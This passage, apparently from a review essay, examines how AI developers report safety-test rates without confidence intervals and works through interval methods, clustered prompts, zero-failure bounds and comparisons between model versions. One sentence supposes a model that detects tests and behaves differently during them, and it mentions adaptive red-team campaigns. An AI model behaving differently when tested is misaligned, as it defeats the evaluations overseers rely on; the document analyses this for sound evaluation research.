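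Noise does matter in one of Stein-Perlman's examples. Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network hacking challenges and Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved none. If the two successes had fallen at random among the eight results, both would have gone to Opus 4 about 21% of the time. So the test could not reliably rank the models. Whether it could show that either was safe is a separate question.

One commenter pushed back on Stein-Perlman's post, defending high thresholds for declaring a model dangerous by arguing that the tests leave out abilities that matter in real work, such as long-term memory. This argument may justify a developer's conclusion, but it also implies that the test scores are weak evidence.

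*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), published in November with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a gentler form of the argument. Batalis, a biochemist, asks what an experiment measured and which claims that supports. Picking the capital of Laos from four options does not show that a model could name the city unprompted, and spotting planted errors in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help a user fix a failed experiment. Batalis says this isn't a criticism of the tests, which can be well designed for their own purpose.

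The same problem affects safety rates. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They showed each agent a moment from a real phone session where the next tap mattered, such as a payment screen in the middle of a song download, and recorded whether it took the safe action, the unsafe action or neither. An agent called AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, so a conventional table could have listed it as 90.5% harmless. But it took the safe action in 19.0% of cases, and in the remaining 71.5% it tapped somewhere irrelevant or otherwise failed to engage with the decision. A 95% margin of about 2.2 points around the 90.5% would be correct, but it would not show readers that most of the harmless results were failures to engage.

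Anthropic's openness has made some of this criticism possible. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, looks for gaps between the card's narrative and its evidence, starting with the circularity of self-evaluation. It also calls Anthropic more transparent than any other frontier lab and says the analysis depended on that transparency.

### The exact-count defence

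Tang and colleagues also give an unusually clear reason for omitting intervals. In their statistical appendix, they describe their percentages as "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets", rather than estimates from repeated training runs, and say they therefore emphasise exact rates over error bars for each model. In their main analysis of 684 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the safe action in 424 (62.0%) and Seed 2.0 Pro in 405 (59.2%). Anyone who recounts the same outputs under the same rules will get these numbers.

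Convenience is not the only reason to report exact counts without an interval. An examiner who marks every paper in a class doesn't put a margin of error on the class average. A developer may likewise keep a list of prompts that its models must handle correctly, and want to know only how many the new model gets wrong. The usual interval also assumes that test cases were drawn at random, which they rarely are. Tang and colleagues deliberately added kinds of cases that were scarce, chose 700 of 736 validated candidates to cover a range of situations, and later set aside 16 that a program could not score. Only 17.1% of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. A defender of exact counts can fairly ask what population the interval is supposed to describe.

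Miller answers by assuming a population of questions, the "question universe" of Anthropic's post, which he calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". He openly supposes that a test's questions are drawn from it at random, and this lets a researcher study the underlying skill and not just the particular questions. Bean and colleagues similarly describe test items as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible items, though their own figures show that the sample is seldom drawn at random.

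*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives each side's quantity a name. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the test questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, each quantity needs its own interval, and the one for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for which questions the testers happened to include. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly across the wider universe.

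The critics and defenders are mostly answering different questions, and the relevant one depends on what the developer claims. The exact count supports the claim that Gemini took the safe action in 19 more of these 684 cases than Seed, but not the claim that Gemini is safer than Seed at risky moments on a phone, which extends to moments outside the set. Under Miller's assumption, the simple formula gives each model's rate a 95% margin of about 3.6 percentage points, and the gap between the models is 2.8 points. Tang and colleagues say that their main conclusions do not rest on marginal differences between neighbouring models.

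They do draw general conclusions, though, including that skill at ordinary phone tasks does not reliably predict safe choices (a correlation of 0.239 across the eight agents) but does predict whether an agent does anything relevant at all (0.906). They present both figures as descriptive. If the eight agents were a random sample of such systems, the usual approximate 95% intervals would run from −0.56 to 0.81 for the weak correlation and from 0.56 to 0.98 for the strong one. The strong correlation would then still be evidence about other agents, but the weak one would be compatible with skill being a strong predictor of safe choices.

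Release documents routinely make general claims of this sort. A developer that calls a model safer than its predecessor is making a claim about requests that customers have yet to send. The developer could rely on the exact-count defence if it limited its claim to the test set, but few readers care about the test set for its own sake.

### Fixed prompts, variable answers

Even a claim limited to the test set can need an interval, because a model's answers vary between runs of the test. Tang and colleagues contrast their rates with estimates from repeated training runs, but answers vary even without retraining. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICLR, lists other sources of variation that remain when the prompts stay the same: the hardware, the agent's environment, and the evaluation procedure, including language models used as judges.

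How much randomness remains depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 1% on 500 prompts. If prompt *i* has failure probability *pᵢ*, and the answers are independent, the number of failures on a rerun with the same prompts has a variance equal to the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The square root of that sum is the typical variation:

| How the model fails | Expected failures | Typical variation, same prompts | Typical variation, fresh prompts |
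|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts fail every time, the rest never | 5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 10 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| All 500 prompts fail 1% of the time | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The exact-count defence is fully correct for the first row, where a rerun will always give five failures. It does not help in the last row, where holding the prompts fixed removes none of the randomness. A developer that runs each prompt once will usually report about 99% in all three cases, and would have to collect several answers to each prompt to tell them apart.

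NIST found a real contrast of this kind. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about data tables and on a test of whether logical statements are valid. On the table test, the models answered each question more consistently than on the logic test, but their performance varied more between questions. If the models retook both tests with the same questions, their table scores should change less than their logic scores.

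NIST's analysis also partly supports the defenders. When the goal is to measure performance on a fixed test, the simple formula makes the interval too wide because it includes variation from choosing questions, even though the questions will stay the same. An interval calculated for the fixed test corrects this and is narrower, but its width should be zero only if the model and the grader behave identically every time.

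Developers sometimes seem to use this narrower kind. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label that attributes the error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems", and complains that it does not give the bar's length or confidence level. The words "within problems" also suggest that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars describe how much the score would move on a rerun of the same test. A reader who took them as evidence about other problems would be overconfident, even if they were 95% intervals.

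### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Both positions have a problem when testers choose prompts because an earlier model handled them badly, as OpenAI does for some of its tests. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. One run produces about 100 failures, and the testers keep those prompts as a hard test set, on which the old model's safety rate in that run is 0%. If they test the same unchanged model again, it will fail on only about 10 of them and score about 90%, because much of what they selected was bad luck.

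OpenAI reruns its earlier models, and a fresh run of the old model on the chosen prompts removes this illusion. But selecting prompts that the old model failed can still make the new model look safer than it is. Suppose the old model always fails on a particular 100 of the 1,000 prompts, while the new model always fails on 100 prompts scattered at random across the set. Both are 90% safe on the full set. On the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 90%. Rerunning the models would give the same scores, even though the new model is no safer overall.

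Miller's assumption doesn't make the comparison valid, because the population of prompts has changed. The new model's 90%, with a margin of about 6 points, correctly describes its performance on prompts that the old model fails. The developer can truthfully say that the new model fixes about nine-tenths of the old one's known failures, which is useful to know. To say that it fails less often in general, the developer would need prompts chosen without looking at either model's results.

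Choosing which model to release by its score on the test prompts creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 training snapshots, each with a true safety rate of 98%, on 500 prompts and releases the one with the best score. If the snapshots' chance errors are independent, the best one will typically show about five failures, when the expected number is ten. The developer would report 99%, with a simple 95% interval of 98.1% to 99.9%, which excludes the true rate. If all the snapshots were tested on the same prompts, their errors would be partly correlated and the bias would be smaller. The developer could avoid the bias by testing the chosen snapshot again on new prompts.

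### Objections to error bars, and developers' explanations

Some researchers doubt that error bars are worth the effort. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) criticises the growing list of statistical questions that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks its authors. He finds it interesting if a machine solves even one problem on a 15-problem mathematics test, whatever the standard error, and advises readers to "Just look at the answers!" He thinks the field has advanced by trying things that felt right, and he calls statistics a set of arbitrary rules for granting approval.

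This is a good argument about capability, where a single success can prove that something is possible. It works less well for safety rates, because a developer comparing 98.4% with 99.0% is making a claim about frequency, and one harmful answer proves only that harm is possible. Outsiders usually can't check most of the answers, because release documents print only a few. Recht would probably consider that the bigger fault. He complains that NeurIPS makes authors explain their error bars but not release their code, and in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025) he credits the field's success to open data, code that anyone can rerun, and competitive testing.

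Recht also says he understands why regulators require statistical tests when they approve medicines. A release document resembles that case more than a conference paper does, since developers use safety tests to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Recht quotes in reply, sympathises with engineers who don't want to be told how to do research, but makes an exception for rules that serve safety or public policy.

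A related worry is that error bars make weak tests look rigorous. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, Jessica Hullman (2025) criticised the dismissal of statistics in machine learning. A commenter replied that systematic error is usually much larger than sampling error, so precise information about sampling error only confuses people. Hullman shares some of this concern, but asks what else would bring researchers' claims into line with their evidence, and whether anyone is really content with error bars whose meaning nobody can identify. The commenter is right about many tests, including those where better methods raised a score from 5% to 100%. But that doesn't mean readers are better off without the sampling error, since they can at least use it to see when chance alone could explain a difference.

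*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* reprints a comment by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, the frankest account from inside a developer. Sanders saw no deep reason for omitting error bars, which he said OpenAI does measure internally, and blamed bad convention, laziness and an effort to write for a worldwide audience. Readability is a fair concern, but OpenAI has since printed labelled 95% intervals for GPT-6 Astra's static jailbreak test in a document for the same audience. If the company already has the intervals, cost is a poor excuse for leaving them out, and printing them would not reveal any secret test prompts.

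Sanders's more serious point was that people can disagree about the sample size. He imagined a science test with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers to each question and one trained model. The repeated answers in Kaur's Claude 2 example raise the same difficulty. The right sample size depends on whether the developer wants to describe results on these questions or on others like them, and the developer can address the objection by stating which calculation it used.

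## How wide are the intervals that the documents leave out?

A reader can work out the missing interval with a calculator, given the safety rate and the number of prompts used to measure it. Most safety rates are near 100%, where the correct interval extends further towards failure than the usual plus-or-minus interval. The interval is wider still if the prompts are related to one another.

Anthropic's test of election integrity for Fable 5.1 is a good place to start, because the card gives the number of prompts. The test has 300 election-related requests that break Anthropic's usage rules and 300 that don't. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless answers to 99.67% of the rule-breaking requests, so the arithmetic is:

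- failures: 0.33% of 300 = 1
- standard error: √(0.00333 × 0.99667 / 300) ≈ 0.00333, or 0.333 percentage points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.333 ≈ 0.65 points

Anthropic prints ± 0.66%, so the ± in this table is a 95% margin, not a standard error. Readers of the company's 2025 card had to guess which of the two the ± meant.

With one failure in 300, the range runs from 99.01% to 100.33%, but no model can be more than 100% harmless. On claude.ai the same model had no failures in 300, and Anthropic reports that result as 100% with no margin of error. A reader who took both entries literally would be certain about the model after no failures but not after one.

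### Why the usual formula fails near 100%

The simple formula is called the normal approximation because it assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. It uses the observed rate to calculate both the centre and the width of the interval. If a test by chance finds fewer failures than the true rate would produce on average, the formula gives a failure rate that is too low and a margin that is too narrow.

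The bell curve is also the wrong shape. If a model fails once in 300 prompts on average, a particular test might produce three or four failures, but it can't produce fewer than zero. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate, when the failure rate is below 1 / (1 + *n*/*z*²), where *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96. In a test of ordinary size, this happens whenever there are one, two or three failures.

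Three other methods avoid this. In each, *k* is the number of failures.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the bell curve but measures the standard error differently. It includes every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p* gives:

( *k* + *z*²/2 ) / ( *n* + *z*² ) ± [ *z* / ( *n* + *z*² ) ] × √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 )

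The centre of this interval is roughly the failure rate the test would have given with two more failures and two more passes. For one failure in 300, the centre is 2.92 / 303.84, or 0.96%, and the margin is 0.90 percentage points, so the interval is 0.06% to 1.86%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of failures when the prompts are independent. The upper limit is the true rate at which a result of *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more failures would be equally improbable. With one failure in 300, the upper limit is the solution of

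(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ = 0.025

which a computer finds to be 1.84%. The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one.

A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible true rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Updating this prior with the results gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval is its middle 95%. Readers who accept the prior can treat the interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, which they can't do with a confidence interval.

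| Method | Harmless rate, 1 failure in 300 | Harmless rate, no failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 99.01% to 100.32% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 98.14% to 99.94% | 98.74% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.16% to 99.99% | 98.78% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 98.16% to 99.92% | 98.78% to 99.99% |

The three better methods give nearly the same intervals. For one failure in 300, their upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 54, compared with one in 101 under the normal approximation. Under the better methods, the two results that Anthropic prints so differently differ little, since their intervals mostly overlap.

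The correction is smaller for a test with more failures, but it still matters. In the earlier example of 5 failures in 500 prompts, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.43% to 2.32%. The company expecting a million requests would have to plan for as many as 23,200 unsafe answers rather than 18,700.

### How often each method is right

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes, from 3 questions to 100. They ran this experiment of 80,000 simulated tests five times, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, which is called its coverage.

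With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests, because resampling a test that contains no failures can never produce one. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

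A shortfall of 2.5 points may not sound serious, but the 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about one in fifty of those rates is within a point of either end, which is where many safety rates lie. For a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1%, coverage follows directly from the binomial distribution:

| Method | Coverage with 100 prompts | Coverage with 500 prompts |
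|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 63% | 87% |
| Wilson | 92% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 92% | 96% |

Coverage is only 63% because the model has a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts. The normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which misses the true rate. Even with 500 prompts, the interval misses the true rate about 13% of the time instead of the nominal 5%, and nearly all of those misses make the model look safer than it is.

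Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Clopper-Pearson may also be a reasonable choice for safety rates, because its extra width makes it more cautious and makes little practical difference. In the election test, the worst plausible failure rates from the three methods are within 0.03 points of each other.

The usual objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the choice of prior. A uniform prior is odd for a modern chatbot, because it treats a 70% failure rate as just as likely as a 0.7% one. With 300 prompts this hardly matters, since the prior has about the same effect as adding one failure and one pass to the results. A developer could get a narrower interval by basing the prior on the low failure rates of its earlier models, but the interval would then depend partly on the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones. Bowyer and colleagues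 prefer a broad prior so that the test results determine the interval.

They acknowledge that the normal approximation is fine when its assumptions hold, and they don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use. SciPy, a free package for the Python programming language, computes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals with one line of code each.

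### Several answers to one prompt

All of these methods assume that the answers are independent of one another. Anthropic's test of its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much the width of an interval depends on that assumption. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the time, which is consistent with 551 refusals in 610 runs. Anthropic reports no interval for this figure.

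If the 610 runs were independent, the simple formula would give a margin of 2.3 points. If the model always did the same thing with a given request, the runs would provide only 61 independent answers, and the margin would be 7.4 points.

The truth depends on the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which measures how alike answers from the same group are. It is 0 if two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always match. Suppose each group has *m* answers and each answer has variance σ². The variance of a group's total is *m*σ² for the answers themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the group's average:

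(σ²/*m*) × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ ]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance if the answers were independent. The part inside is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates that variance. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the uncorrected margin by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected margin.

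Kaur gives the example of ten prompts per group with a ρ of 0.1, a weak resemblance within groups, for which the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A test with 1,000 answers would carry as much information as 526 independent ones, and its margin would be 38% wider than the simple formula gives.

Repeating each prompt still helps somewhat, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, prompts range evenly from ones the model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong, so ρ is one third. Running each prompt twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

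Miller advises testers to average the scores for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the answers as if each came from a new prompt gives the wrong standard error. A developer can easily follow this advice, but an outsider who sees only 90.3% and 610 runs cannot, because the calculation requires the rate for each prompt.

### Prompts that resemble one another

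Different prompts can also be related, for example because testers translated them from one original or generated them from one scenario. For such cases Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of grouping from the test results:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers *i* and *j* from the same group. If the answers in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises above SE. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error stays close to SE.

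Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, is the closest of the three to a multilingual safety test. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

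*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how well the design effect predicts the real spread of scores. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and recorded how much the score varied between sets.

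The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case but only 51% in the second.

The value of ρ for these templates was about 0.74. For tasks drawn from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.035. With a range this wide, testers need to measure ρ and can't simply assume a value. These were also tests of capability, so neither figure necessarily applies to harmful requests. Applied to the Claude Code test, the different values give very different margins:

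| Resemblance between runs of one prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin on 90.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, unrelated | 1.0 | 610 | 2.3 points |
| ρ = 0.1, as in Kaur's example | 1.9 | 321 | 3.2 points |
| ρ = 0.33, as in Miller's example | 4.0 | 153 | 4.7 points |
| ρ = 0.74, as in Qiu's mathematics templates | 7.7 | 80 | 6.5 points |
| ρ = 1, always alike | 10.0 | 61 | 7.4 points |

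Clustered methods can be unreliable when there are too few groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resampled whole templates, and its coverage was 97% with 50 templates but 85% with ten. On the programming test, when all 40 tasks came from one project, its coverage was zero, because a sample from one project contains no information about how projects differ. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size. Anthropic's influence-operations test has only 16 scenarios, few enough for this problem to matter.

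Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other results on the same test. On the programming test, the published results of ten earlier systems predicted how much the typical spread for 119 others would increase when the tasks were concentrated in a few projects. The prediction was within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. On both tests, widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect brought its coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Developers who rerun their older models on each new safety test already have the data to estimate ρ this way.

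On the mathematics test, however, the textbook formula underestimated the increase in spread by 13% to 21%, because Qiu drew from a limited pool of templates and the formula assumes an unlimited one. When Qiu accounted for the actual sampling plan, the predicted increase for the ten-template design was 3.49-fold, very close to the measured 3.52-fold.

### What a report of no failures means

If a test finds no failures, there is a short way to calculate how high the failure rate could still be. A model with a true failure rate of *p* gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

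- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00
- for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 article on medical statistics by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, after *n* prompts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The bound is one-sided, so all of the 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval leaves 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/*n*.

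For the 300 election prompts that Fable 5.1 handled without a failure on claude.ai, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%. Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and finds that zero failures give an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. Zero failures on 2,100 prompts lower the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701. A developer can report these bounds next to its zero-failure results without collecting new data.

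The same formula can be used in the other direction, to find how often an unsafe model would pass. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts will get through all 520 AdvBench requests without a failure 59.4% of the time. The chance depends heavily on the true rate:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
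|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Zero failures on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would almost certainly fail at least once. But a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 about 95% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence against a rate that low.

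### What a test of a given size can establish

Kaur wrote partly to answer people who had concluded that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the most that one result could shift the odds of an elevated failure rate, given a fixed testing budget. The likelihood ratio Λ measures this shift. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result lowers these odds the most.

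If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same result cuts the odds by about 0.3%, so it should barely change what a reader believes.

Kaur uses this to derive a graded list of claims, with the number of independent prompts a developer needs to make each kind of claim after a clean result. The acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate.

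| Claim after a clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated bound (95% confidence) | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
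| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The left-hand column shows what existing test sets can support. A developer needs only 299 prompts to keep false certification below 5% when the true rate is 1%, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large. AdvBench is large enough to support a claim of a tenfold cut in the odds. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in current system cards, so developers could make stronger claims about common harms than they do now.

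The right-hand column is more discouraging. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one category of harm. If so, no clean result can even halve the odds of a rate of one in 100,000, and the developer must rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, since the rates for harms such as help with biological weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

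How many prompts a developer should run depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur writes *L* for the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. Release is the better choice once the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 1/*L*. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be a hundred times as harmful as a delay, and starts from even odds, the odds must fall to 1/100. This takes 915 prompts if the suspected rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

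The ladder covers only clean results, and a single failure does not always count against a model. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures under the elevated hypothesis and about 2.6 under the acceptable one, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur finds that a clean result outweighs a single failure at this rate, but both results favour the model. For suspected rates below about 0.27%, a single failure is evidence for the elevated rate. Below about 0.13%, it is stronger evidence for the elevated rate than a clean result would be for the acceptable one. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harm, a capability that no number of clean results can rule out.

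### How much rests on independence

All of Kaur's figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent. When prompts are related, a model is more likely to pass all of them by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 prompts in a test 4.9% of the time if the prompts were independent. If they came in 30 groups of ten with a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, it would pass them all about 12% of the time under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of grouped successes and failures. Putting the effective sample size of 158 into the formula for independent prompts gives about 20%, which is too high. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial calculation when grouping matters.

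The difficulty of writing independent prompts is also a better reason than cost to doubt that anyone can test for very rare failures. The limit of 100,000 prompts is Kaur's assumption about cost, and it could become outdated, since Anthropic was already running tens of thousands of prompts per model in 2025. A developer could have a language model write 300,000 harmful requests. But if they were variations on 1,000 themes, even a ρ of 0.05 would make them equivalent to only about 18,800 independent prompts, and more variations on the same themes could not raise that above 20,000.

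The assumption fails most clearly when testers adapt their attacks. Anthropic reports that the outside firm 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity tests and could not produce anything that could be turned into a weapon. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.045% on the success rate. If the testers chose each prompt in light of earlier answers, as attackers usually do, that bound is meaningless. Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contained, and would count a second only if someone started again from scratch.

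A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which an attack method succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of campaigns against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts if the suspected rate were one in 1,000. If the method instead succeeded in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. To measure the real percentages, a developer would have to try the method on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that almost no developers report doing so.

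Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, that few estimates of real failure rates have been published, and that better ways of eliciting harmful behaviour could change what tests can establish. A model that detects tests and behaves differently during them would invalidate the calculation. Its answers would all depend on whether it had detected the test, so thousands of clean results might reveal little about how it behaves with real users.

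## When is a change between two versions larger than the noise?

By the usual standard, a change between two versions exceeds the noise when the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Safety failures are now so rare on many tests that the interval can include zero even when the failure rate halves.

Suppose the old version of a model fails on 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new version fails on 5 of 1,000. The developer could truthfully write that failures halved. If the two versions answered separate sets of independent prompts, the variances of their rates add, so the arithmetic is:

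- difference: 1.0% − 0.5% = 0.5 percentage points
- standard error of the difference: √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1000 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 1000) ≈ 0.00386, or 0.386 points
- 95% interval: 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.386, or −0.26 to 1.26 points
- difference in standard errors: 0.5 / 0.386 ≈ 1.30, which gives a *p*-value of 0.19

The true change could be anything from a fall of 1.26 points to a rise of 0.26 points. Two equally safe versions would differ by at least the observed amount about one time in five. The interval for the ratio of the two failure rates, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from 0.17 to 1.46, so the new version might fail anywhere from 83% less often to 46% more often than the old one. The claim "failures halved" is therefore compatible with no change.

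The bell curve is only a rough guide with so few failures, and a calculation based on coin tosses is more accurate. If the versions are equally safe, each of the 15 failures was equally likely to come from either one. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time, so the evidence of a difference is even weaker than it appeared under the formula. With 15 failures in total, only a split of 12 to 3 or more uneven would reach the 5% threshold.

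### Overlapping intervals and shared prompts

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap will miss some real differences, as Arawjo acknowledges. Suppose the old version fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 16. Their intervals, 1.9% to 4.1% and 0.8% to 2.4%, overlap. But the interval for the difference is 0.1 to 2.7 points, which excludes zero (*p* = 0.04).

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is equivalent to checking whether the difference exceeds the sum of the two margins, 1.06 + 0.78 = 1.84 points. That threshold is too high unless chance moved the two rates by their full margins in opposite directions. The margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 1.31 points, and the observed difference of 1.4 points exceeds it. Checking whether the new rate lies inside the old version's interval sets the threshold too low, because it ignores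 the uncertainty in the new rate.

Developers can usually narrow the interval by giving both versions the same prompts. Only the prompts on which the versions disagree help show which is safer. In the first example, if the new version's five failures were all on prompts that the old version also failed, there would be five disagreements, all in the new version's favour. If the two versions were equally safe, five disagreements would all favour the same version about 6% of the time. That is much stronger evidence of a difference than 30%, but it still misses the threshold. Miller recommends that developers publish the difference between two models, its paired standard error and the correlation between their scores. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two rates alone.

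### How many prompts would detect a halving?

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a stated size. The number of prompts needed for a given power follows from two conditions. The test announces a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the real difference is δ, the observed one varies around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, that point must coincide with the threshold:

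- δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE
- δ = 2.80 × SE
- SE² = [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / *n*
- *n* = 2.80² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / δ²

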